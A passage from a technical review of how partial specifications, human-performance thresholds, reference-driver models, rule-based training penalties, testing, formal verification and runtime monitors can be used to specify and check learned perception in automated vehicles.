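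Like SMIRK's accuracy target, both requirements constrain averages, so neither is a partial specification in Salay and Czarnecki's strict sense. A detector that outputs "no" for every image meets both, just as it satisfies every invariant. The human threshold therefore extends whatever the model does on clear images to degraded ones. People still have to label the clear images to specify what the model should do on them.

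The threshold is also lower than the paper's title suggests. Hu and colleagues limited the viewing time to a fifth of a second to make the comparison with a neural network fair, since the brain can process an image repeatedly if given longer. A driver usually has more time and can probably see through more frost than the participants could.

### Thirteen networks against the threshold

None of the 13 image classifiers the team tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Most of the ImageNet models came close. On images with frost, the best of them fell from 99.74 per cent accuracy to 99.54. The gaps were wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, where one model dropped from 99.36 per cent to 91.33 when the contrast changed.

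The overall verdict is less informative than it sounds, because the test is very strict. If $m_0$ is the accuracy on originals, $m_{t_c}$ the accuracy on altered images and $\sigma$ the spread of the difference between them, a model passes only if

$$m_0 - m_{t_c} + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0$$

For ResNet50, a widely used network, random noise reduced accuracy from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, with a spread of 0.61 percentage points. The left side comes to about 1.45 points, so the network fails the test. But to pass with the same spread, ResNet50 would have had to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put it above 100 per cent. Larger batches of test images would reduce the spread and make the test fairer.

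The rankings are more useful because they show a weakness that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on accuracy, both in an existing benchmark and by the new method, but last on keeping its answers unchanged.

A carmaker could not copy these thresholds. The threshold for accuracy under frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and neither dataset consists of images taken from a moving car. The carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians, taken by the car's own camera on the roads it will use. This is feasible, since the 5,000 judgments for one kind of image change took only 1,000 seconds of viewing time.

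### From classifiers to detectors

A car's detector also has to report where a person is. Two years before the ImageNet study, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, had tried a human-based robustness requirement on an object detector. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, offer a more general method, which splits detection into finding an object and naming it. The precision of the whole is the product of the two parts:

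$$Precision_{detection} = Precision_{location} \times Precision_{class \mid location}$$

People can do the two tasks, locating and naming, in separate timed experiments, and researchers can reuse the results for other vision tasks that contain the same steps. A model that meets the human-based requirement for each part also meets it for the whole, but meeting it for the whole does not guarantee meeting it for each part. For example, if a change to the image raises precision in locating from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers precision in naming from 0.9 to 0.8, the product stays at 0.72 even though naming has got worse.

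Separate scores for locating and naming matter when choosing a detector. Two models had the same average precision, 0.39, at detecting people in a public data set. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far they met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, while the second scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for naming. The second would be better for a slow shuttle that stops for anything solid, but a car whose predictions depend on the label would need the first.

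In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 21 networks. Participants now chose among 16 categories, and the images ranged from intact to completely ruined. No network matched people's accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. The best three networks did better than people in heavy noise, with a visual change above 0.85.

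The networks were current at the time, but the best known of them, DINOv2, dates from 2023, and newer models may have closed some of the gap. Shen and colleagues scored each network by dividing people's average lead over it by people's average accuracy and subtracting the result from 1, so a network that never falls behind people scores 1. Further training on about 12,000 images raised a standard ResNet-50's score for frost from 0.52 to 0.69.

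### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

For whole vehicles, regulators compare the car's driving with a person's. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways. It sets some requirements as numbers, such as a following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. For collision risks in conditions it does not specify, it uses a human driver as the standard. The system must minimise those risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria.

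An annex turns this driver into two computer models, which regulators can use as guidance on whether a crash was preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the models respond when a slower car cuts in from the next lane. In the first model, the driver does not react until the other car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Braking reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

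To calculate where this puts the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions, suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car cuts in at a steady 20 m/s.

- During the reaction time of 1.15 seconds, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres.
- Full braking then takes 3.9 metres to bring the two speeds level.

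The modelled driver avoids the crash if the gap is at least 21 metres when the other car leaves its zone. If the gap is smaller, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the automated car isn't required to avoid it either. For a driver who brakes half a second sooner, the limit would be 16 metres.

Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving, removed the driver's braking from each, and let the models respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have been crashes. The first model did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the real driver 27 times, with a median delay of half a second, and it had three crashes that the real drivers had avoided. In those three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model's reaction time is fixed however urgent the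 situation is.

The second model in the annex predicts the paths of both cars and can brake gently in advance. It had no crashes, but it braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events. In five of those 28, it braked more than two seconds earlier. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. If used as a benchmark, it could classify a crash as preventable when no person would have braked early enough to prevent it.

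The sample is small, covers only cut-ins, and leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted. It also consists of near-crashes, so it favours drivers who avoided a collision. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and none had been selected for being careful, so a model of a careful driver should do at least as well as they did. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

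### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses its own reference driver, called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober, alert driver who is already looking in the right place, a standard most drivers don't always meet. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company compares its software with NIEON in simulated conflicts that another road user starts, and counts both total collisions and those that cause injury.

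NIEON's response time depends on the situation. Waymo fitted it to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road, as a straight line:

$$T_{response} = \alpha + \beta\, T_{ramp}$$

Here $T_{ramp}$ is the ramp-up time, over which the first sign of a conflict grows into clear evidence of one. A car that swerves across suddenly has a short ramp-up time and gets a quick response, while one that drifts over gets a slower one. The UN's first model does not account for this urgency. Waymo sets the strictness of the test through $\alpha$, so the benchmark still depends on the tested company's own judgment of acceptable risk.

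In 2022 Waymo reported results from simulating real fatal crashes with either its software or NIEON replacing the driver who had to respond. NIEON prevented 62.5 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. The software did well against a demanding benchmark, but the results come from Waymo's own simulations of a small number of crashes.

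They also cover only the last few seconds. The simulation starts when a conflict is about to develop, but much of careful driving is staying out of conflicts, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked vans. A reference driver that only responds to conflicts cannot show whether the software does this.

### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human standard for self-driving vehicles but gives no formula for it. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for the roads to become safer as a result. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that this phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving. An official who authorises a vehicle has to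 apply the benchmark to all its future driving, whereas courts apply it to particular drivers after the event.

The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively, behaving predictably and staying within the limits of the design. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of "careful and competent", but most respondents described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, so the department based its principles on behaviour too.

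Other authorities also use driving tests to interpret the phrase "careful and competent driver". Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That standard is higher than passing an ordinary driving test, which shows how widely interpretations of the phrase can vary.

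The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to produce meaningful statistics, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These are fair reasons to judge behaviour at the start. But the department also assumes that vehicles which show careful and competent behaviour will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A similar assumption is reasonable for people. An examiner who watches a candidate for 40 minutes doesn't need to check whether she can recognise a man in a wheelchair, because anyone who drives that well surely can. For a learned component, good driving on the test route is little evidence of that ability. The department does expect evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, which can cover far more situations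 than a driving test if someone thinks to include them.

The standard is not yet fully in force. The consultation has closed, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that officials will analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement. techUK, a technology industry body, supports the standard but wants more guidance on what it means. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports plans to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027. Operators who want to run driverless pilots before then must already show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The self-driving taxis that Uber and the British company Wayve launched in London in September 2026 still carry safety drivers, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

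### Where people are a poor yardstick

People see badly in fog and darkness, so a requirement based on human sight permits a machine to fail there too, even if its sensors could do better. In Tempe, at night, Uber's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. Engineers can treat the human level as a minimum and demand more of a car with lidar or radar, but they then need another source for the higher requirement. Careful drivers also compensate for poor sight by slowing down, which a standard for the whole vehicle can take into account but a threshold for images can't.

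Another weakness is that the changes made to the images are artificial. Software can add frost to a photograph, but real frost on a windscreen also scatters the light of oncoming headlamps. VIF is valid only for changes that resemble a local loss of signal plus random noise, so the method doesn't cover a pedestrian half hidden by a van. $\Delta_v$ is also an average over the whole image, so it doesn't show what has happened to a small part of it. In one of SMIRK's images, a distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide and 40 high fills less than 0.2 per cent of the frame. A patch of frost could hide the person and hardly affect $\Delta_v$.

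Photographs of real frost would be more realistic, but the measure needs the same moment of traffic with and without frost, which nobody can photograph. Hu and colleagues also assumed that every strength of a change is equally likely, which they acknowledge may not suit every place (heavy snow matters less in the tropics). Artificial tests are most useful when a model fails them. If light artificial frost makes a detector miss people, engineers have found a fault, but a pass is only weak evidence that the detector will work in real frost.

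The hardest problem is that machines make mistakes no person would make. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how four kinds of random noise affected people's accuracy. The networks, however, coped better with heavy noise when its values followed a uniform distribution than when they followed a bell curve. A tester who relies on human eyes would see no reason to try both. The rule of Hu and colleagues covers this case in principle, because it forbids any change of answer that people would not make. But engineers can test only the image changes they think of, and an average over random samples can miss a rare pattern that reliably fools the network.

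A car that makes strange mistakes is not necessarily more dangerous overall, since it also avoids human ones such as texting or falling asleep. But its mistakes can harm different people than a human driver's would. A detector could miss no more pedestrians than a careful driver does and still miss nearly every wheelchair user. The British draft addresses this with a principle against any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group of road users. To apply it, someone has to decide which groups to count separately and collect enough images of each.

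## What do partial specifications achieve in training, testing and proof?

Before a car reaches a public road, developers can train its network to obey a rule about pedestrians or traffic lights, search for inputs on which the network breaks the rule, or try to prove that no such input exists within some range.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, to reduce a number called the loss. The loss normally measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. Developers can add a term that grows when the outputs break a rule. This term depends only on the outputs, so the rule can guide training even on unlabelled images.

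A logical rule is either satisfied or broken, though, while training needs a quantity that improves gradually. Take the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and suppose the network gives "red" a score of 0.9 and "green" a score of 0.6. Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so "not red" is true to degree 0.1 and "not green" to degree 0.4. The rule requires at least one of the two, which means that developers also need a fuzzy version of "or". Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, compare the three most common:

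| Version | Truth of "a or b" | Truth of the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(a, b) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(a + b, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty is 1 minus the truth of the rule. In the Gödel version, it equals the lower of the two scores, here "green", so training reduces only that score. The product version reduces both scores, but "green" more strongly. The Łukasiewicz version reduces both equally and stops once they add up to 1. None of these penalties depends on which light is on. If the light is green, the Gödel and product versions mainly reduce the correct score, and only the labels can counteract that.

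With many rules, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{labels} + \alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

where $t(r_i)$ is the truth of rule $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the rules count compared with the labels. A large $\alpha$ makes violations expensive but not impossible. As *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) points out, a penalty cannot guarantee that the network will obey the rule on new images.

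### Correcting the output

Developers can guarantee compliance with the rules by changing the network's output before it is used. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, do this with a MaxSAT solver, which finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies every rule. In their experiments, the solver took at most about a millisecond.

Suppose a label counts as predicted when its score is above 0.5, so the network has predicted both "red" and "green". If every change carries the same penalty, the solver could drop either label. The team therefore also tried a weighted penalty, the label's score multiplied by the network's average precision for that label, which measures how reliable its predictions of that label have been. If the precision is 0.5 for both colours, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for dropping "red" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for dropping "green",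 so the solver drops "green".

But suppose the network's precision is 0.4 for red lights and 0.8 for green ones. The penalty is now 0.36 for dropping "red" and 0.48 for dropping "green", so the planner receives "green". If the light is red, the corrected answer satisfies the rule but is more dangerous than the contradiction, which the planner could have detected as an error.

### 243 rules for road scenes

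Giunchiglia, Stoian and their team tried both remedies on ROAD, a set of 22 driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. ROAD has about 122,000 frames and 560,000 boxes around road users and traffic lights, according to Khan's *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023). Each box has labels, chosen from a list of 41, for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is.

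The team wrote 243 rules about these labels. Most, 214, forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green. Two require every box to have a type and everything except a traffic light to have a location. The other 27 link labels to one another; for example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the rules permit about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

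The team kept only rules that every label from the human annotators satisfied. This excluded "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians often ignore, as the woman in Tempe did. It also excluded the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some annotators broke it by mistake.

The team then trained six video networks on the labels alone. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for counting a label as predicted, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule. More accurate networks did not necessarily comply better with the rules. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, show one network labelling a traffic light red and, one frame later, both red and green.

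The 90 per cent figure is probably less serious than it sounds. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require a type and a location, and most predictions broke about two. Many of the violations may therefore come from boxes where the network was unsure of every label, rather than from contradictory labels. However, all six networks did sometimes predict that a traffic light was both red and green.

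The remedies had different effects on accuracy and compliance. Accuracy is measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and labelling them correctly. The figures are averages over the six networks, and those for the penalty are from its Łukasiewicz version, which was the most accurate.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | over 90% |
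| Penalty during training | 30.3 | no significant reduction |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.3 | none |
| Correction with weighted changes | 29.6 | none |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 30.4 | none |

Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each remedy, which slightly exaggerates the remedies' benefit when the gains are this small. The same applies to the best network's rise from 30.78 to 31.81 with both remedies. But the table shows that developers can obtain full compliance with these rules while losing almost no accuracy.

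One likely reason the penalty left so many violations is that a box without labels satisfies 241 of the 243 rules, so its average penalty per rule is tiny. The fuzzy version of a rule can also be satisfied when the labels that pass the threshold violate the rule. If ten object types each score 0.1, their scores add up to 1, so the Łukasiewicz version treats "the box has a type" as fully satisfied, although no type comes near a threshold of 0.5.

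Even perfect compliance with the 243 rules is weak evidence that a network is safe. The rules exclude impossible combinations of labels, so they cannot catch a mistake that produces a possible one. A network that labels a child crossing the road as a parked car can satisfy every rule, because real parked cars have the same combination of labels.

### Newer networks and fewer labels

Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *MOD-CL*, repeated the exercise with YOLOv8, a more modern detector. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The original baseline scored 0.40, the new detector 0.54, and the new detector with a penalty 0.61. Most of the total gain came from replacing the detector. The penalty helped mainly by increasing the share of objects found. They also corrected the detector's outputs with a solver, so the final labels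 obeyed every rule.

A better detector doesn't learn the rules by itself either. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reports that DETR, another newer detector, satisfied all the ROAD-R rules in only 27.5 per cent of frames. Correction raised this to 100 per cent and barely changed F1, which went from 0.457 to 0.461. The 27.5 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier result for single boxes, because a frame fails if even one of its boxes breaks a rule.

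Rules help most when labels are scarce. Stoian and colleagues compared the three penalties by training the same kind of network on different shares of the labelled data. With a fifth of the labels, the Gödel penalty raised accuracy from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the labels, it reduced accuracy from 33.39 to 32.16, and only the Łukasiewicz penalty still helped. This makes sense, because a network with enough examples can learn many of the regularities from the data. The team estimated that calculating the penalty in the standard way would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. They reduced this to less than 25 by skipping the many labels that do not occur in a given rule.

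The rules can also improve the data. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) describes a larger collection of driving video from American cities, with 251 rules adapted from the Oxford set. Before training, the team checked the human labels against the rules and sent violations back to the annotators. After four rounds, they had corrected the labels of 6,276 tracked objects. Adding a penalty to the training raised accuracy on locations from 15.72 to 16.89, but slightly reduced it on actions and made training take about 2.75 times as long. Correcting the labels may be more worthwhile, since it also helps developers who train without a penalty.

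Two papers report better results with penalties. In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond* (2026), which used data unrelated to driving, networks trained with a penalty obeyed the rules in more than 97 per cent of cases, while an ordinary network did so in about a third at best. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) includes a driving task, in which one rule lets the car drive on exactly when it has permission and nothing is in the way. A penalty improved compliance in almost all the cases tested. So penalties do not always fail as they did in ROAD-R, but developers who need every output to comply still have to enforce the rules on the output itself.

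### Testing without knowing the right answer

Testers can use partial specifications even on a network that someone else has trained. In metamorphic testing, they change an input and check whether the new output is related to the original one as it should be. The simplest relations are invariants, and others are inequalities. For example, if a tester adds a red light to a scene, the car should go more slowly, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct speed in either scene.

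In 2018, Yuchi Tian, Kexin Pei and colleagues presented DeepTest, an influential early testing tool. They added effects such as blur, fog and rain to camera images and checked whether three steering networks still chose nearly the same angle. They reported thousands of errors. But a careful driver may also steer a little differently in fog, so with a tight tolerance the tool reports harmless differences as errors. A looser tolerance reports fewer of these but overlooks real faults.

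*DeepTest* uses relations chosen by hand. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to derive them from traffic rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. For each rule, several models propose a relation in a fixed form, and a check with three yes-or-no questions selects the best. One relation is, in effect, that a car approaching an intersection should slow down when the tool adds a red light at the roadside. The tool finds a recorded scene that fits, adds the light to the image and generates a short video from it. It then compares how the driving system responds to the original and altered scenes.

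Liang and colleagues made one altered version of each of 384 recorded scenes. They report that their tool detected up to 20.55 per cent more violations than the methods they compared it with. They also asked people whether the results looked unsafe. The tool had flagged 44.1 per cent of the cases these people judged, and the people considered about a third of the flagged cases (14.8 per cent of all the cases they judged) to be false alarms.

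Engineers can tolerate one false alarm in three if they review each case, but they can't treat the number of violations as a measure of danger. A pass is even weaker evidence, because a car that slows from 50 km/h to 48 after the red light appears satisfies the relation even if it then drives through the junction.

Rules about consecutive frames have similar weaknesses. *TorchQL* (2023) reports a test of a driving detector with the rule against vanishing objects. On 500 labelled frames, about 63 per cent of the cases the rule flagged were real errors, but it caught only a small share of the detector's mistakes.

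### Searching for a violation in simulation

Metamorphic testing applies changes that someone has chosen to recorded or simulated scenes. Falsification is an automated search for a scene that makes the car break a rule. Engineers choose what may vary, such as when a pedestrian steps out, and a program runs one simulation after another. To guide the search, the program gives each run a robustness score, which measures how far the car was from breaking the rule.

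Suppose the rule is to stay at least a metre from a pedestrian. If $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t \big(d(t) - 1\big)$$

A negative score means the car broke the rule at some point. A car might need 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

- If the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car stops 16 metres away and the score is 15.
- At 30 metres, it stops 6 metres away and the score is 5.
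- At 24.5 metres, it stops half a metre away. The score is −0.5, and the search has found a counterexample.

The score falls as the pedestrian steps out later, so the program can use drops in the score to choose the next test instead of guessing. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that real searches are harder because the score can change abruptly and have many separate low points, so researchers rely on trial-and-error methods that do not need the score to change smoothly.

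A single rule is enough for such a search, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that falsification depends on specifications designed by hand and that engineers use it mainly on whole systems. The specification is fairly easy to write for a whole car in a simulator, because the simulator places the pedestrian and has the exact distance. No rule for recognising a pedestrian in an image is needed. The grounding problem returns only when engineers ask whether the simulated images are realistic enough for the car's camera software to respond as it would on the road.

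Engineers still have to judge whether a counterexample shows a fault. The car in the example braked as well as it could, so the violation is a fault only if the car should have been driving more slowly, perhaps because parked vans hid the pavement. Without further limits, the search will also find a pedestrian who jumps out five metres ahead, too close for any car at that speed to avoid. Engineers therefore have to specify what the simulated people may reasonably do, and they can use the assumptions listed in IEEE 2846. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed a violation.

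### Proof on a network with two neurons

Proof can rule out violations for every input in a chosen range, including those that nobody has tried. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a program can calculate limits on its output for the whole range at once. This is bound propagation. Consider a network with two inputs and two artificial neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero (engineers call such a neuron a ReLU):

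$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, $x_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the specification requires $y \le 0.3$. The simplest method computes an interval for each step.

- $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does $x_1 + x_2$.
- Both are always positive, so the two neurons leave them unchanged.
- The lowest possible difference is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and the highest is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

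Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, the method can't prove the requirement, even though it is true. Both neurons leave their inputs unchanged, so $y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2$, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval method gets 0.4 because it combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other. The highest value requires $x_1$ to be 1.1 and the lowest requires it to be 0.9, but $x_1$ can't be both at once.

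The program can improve the bound by cutting the input range into pieces. Halving the range of each of the two inputs gives four smaller boxes. For the box with $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.0 and $x_2$ from −0.1 to 0, the first neuron lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.8 and 1.0, so $y$ is at most 0.3. None of the other three boxes gives a higher limit, so the proof succeeds. But halving the range of each of $n$ inputs gives $2^n$ boxes, which is far too many to check for a camera image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

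The program can also carry formulas through the network instead of intervals. Here it would find that $x_1$ cancels out and get the exact limit of 0.2 straight away. This is harder when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, because its output then follows a bent line, which the program replaces with straight lines above and below. If the input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(z + 1)/2$, which gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the real output is 0. Such errors add up over many layers. The program can avoid them by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, but with $k$ such neurons there may be $2^k$ cases.

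A failed proof can mean that the network breaks the rule or that the bounds are too loose. A successful proof is reliable within the range it covers, provided the software and its arithmetic are correct.

### From aircraft to images

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method that splits neurons into cases only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the system's networks has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One rule was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead and approaching. The team proved several such rules and found counterexamples to others. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write the rules without defining what an aircraft looks like.

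Today's tools handle many more kinds of network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on problems that ranged from ACAS Xu to image recognition. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries formulas through the network and splits the problem into cases where necessary. Besides simple networks, it supports the convolutional networks common in image recognition and the transformers behind language models. Supporting a type of network does not guarantee that it can prove a given property of a network of any size. A tool that reaches no answer within a problem's time limit gets no points for that problem.

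A typical image verification problem is to determine whether a network's label for one photograph can change when every pixel may change by a small amount. The partial specification here is an invariant for the neighbourhood of that one image. A network that satisfies it may still mislabel the photograph, and the proof doesn't cover other photographs. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) addresses a problem closer to driving, which is whether small changes to an image can make a network break ROAD-R rules that it previously obeyed.

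Fog and darkness change an image a lot. If engineers let every pixel vary enough to include a night scene, they also include a vast number of images that no camera could take. A network that fails on those images may still work well on the road.

### Steering between the tested conditions

In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, proposed a range of images that is much easier to handle. In the driving simulator CARLA, they recorded two pictures from exactly the same position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended them:

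$$x(s) = x_{clear} + s\,(x_{cond} - x_{clear}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s = 0$ the picture is clear, and at $s = 1$ the fog or darkness is at full strength. The program handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels, so it can easily split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces. As a result, it could handle steering networks of up to 101,888 neurons, about 340 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

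The networks did nothing but steer, at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h). The specification was that the car must stay in its lane, which left 67 centimetres on either side. To express this as a limit on steering, the team calculated how far a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves a car sideways in a time $T$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the distance between the axles:

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\, \Delta\delta$$

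With $T$ set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. The program then had to prove that the fog or darkness couldn't shift the steering by more than this, averaged over the lap.

For each of two roads, the team tested two networks, one trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions. Excluding the clear-weather cases, which have no disturbance to calculate, leaves 12 comparisons between proof and simulated driving. On the highway, all six agreed. The program proved the limit in the four cases where the car stayed in its lane and could not prove it in the two where the car didn't. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had chosen $T$ by looking at when cars left the lane on that highway. They used the same value on the second road, a city route with tighter bends.

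| Training | Condition on the city route | Simulated drive | Limit proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | fog | left the lane | no |
| Clear only | night | left the lane | no |
| Clear only | low sun | left the lane | no |
| All four | fog | stayed in lane | no |
| All four | night | stayed in lane | no |
| All four | low sun | stayed in lane | yes |

The two disagreements are on the cautious side. The program allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at each of 133 positions, about 14 metres apart, and searched for the worst combination. That combination exceeded the limit by roughly 20 per cent, but no uniform strength exceeded it. This may be a reasonable demand for patchy fog, but not for night, because darkness doesn't come and go every 14 metres.

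For the networks trained only in clear weather, the calculation found violations of the steering limit between the conditions that the team had recorded. On the city route, the calculated steering error in low sun was 37 per cent of the limit at full strength but 187 per cent at a strength of 0.60. In fog, it rose from 69 per cent at full strength to 101 per cent at a strength of 0.41. Both cases would have passed a check that used only the full-strength pictures.

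Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate violations explain why the car left its lane, but they drove every lap at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Something else must have been the cause. Averaging may have hidden the steering errors responsible, since a network that pulls left in one bend and right in the next can leave the lane twice and still have an average error of zero. The refusal to approve these two cases was correct, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The team plans to drive at intermediate strengths, which would show whether the predicted failures are real.

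In the case that the program did approve on the city route, the car drifted almost to the edge of its lane in low sun, using all 67 centimetres of the margin to within rounding. The proof limits how far low sun can change the network's steering from what it would be in clear weather. It doesn't limit the network's ordinary errors, which had already taken the car 40 centimetres off centre on a clear day.

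A blended picture also differs slightly from a picture of milder weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and this pattern changes as the fog thins, but blending fades the whole image by the same proportion. A blend halfway between day and night looks like a double exposure, with the headlights half on. The proof holds for every blended picture at the recorded positions, but a car's camera will capture different pictures at dusk.

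## How can a partial specification be enforced while the vehicle drives?

Proofs and simulated drives test a network on inputs prepared in advance. On the road, the car's software can apply the same written rules to the image the camera has just taken, before a wrong answer reaches the brakes. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this when developers can't make a learned component reliable enough on its own, or can't afford to. Their designs surround the network with ordinary programmed software, and four of them rely on a written rule.

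### Four designs for one detector

A safety envelope gives the safety-critical work to a programmed component that runs alongside the network. Engineers can use it when a stronger requirement, such as "detect obstacles", is completely specifiable. The programmed component reports every solid object, and the car must avoid them all. While avoiding them, the planner can use the network's labels to drive better, perhaps by giving a pedestrian more room than a litter bin. If the network mistakes a woman for a bin, the car may pass too close, but it won't drive into her. Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a "zero error rate", which the design can reach only if the obstacle detector never fails.

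The Simplex architecture comes from control engineering, where a simple and reliable controller takes over from a more capable one. For a pedestrian detector, it works like this:

- The network classifies an object and gives a confidence score.
- If the confidence is high, the car uses the network's answer.
- If it is low, a conservative rule decides. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the rule treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian.

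The car then plans for an object that may move unpredictably. If it applied this rule to everything, it would creep past every bin and bollard. Applying the rule only to doubtful objects slows the car less and still rules out lamp posts.

A runtime monitor checks the network's output against the partial specification. It checks the precondition first, because the output is unreliable if the input violates it, and then checks the postcondition. If the network outputs "no" for a standing figure with a head and limbs (the condition $Ped1$), or "yes" for something 10 feet tall (which violates $Ped2$), the monitor reports an error. The car then switches the function off and moves to a safe state, such as a controlled stop.

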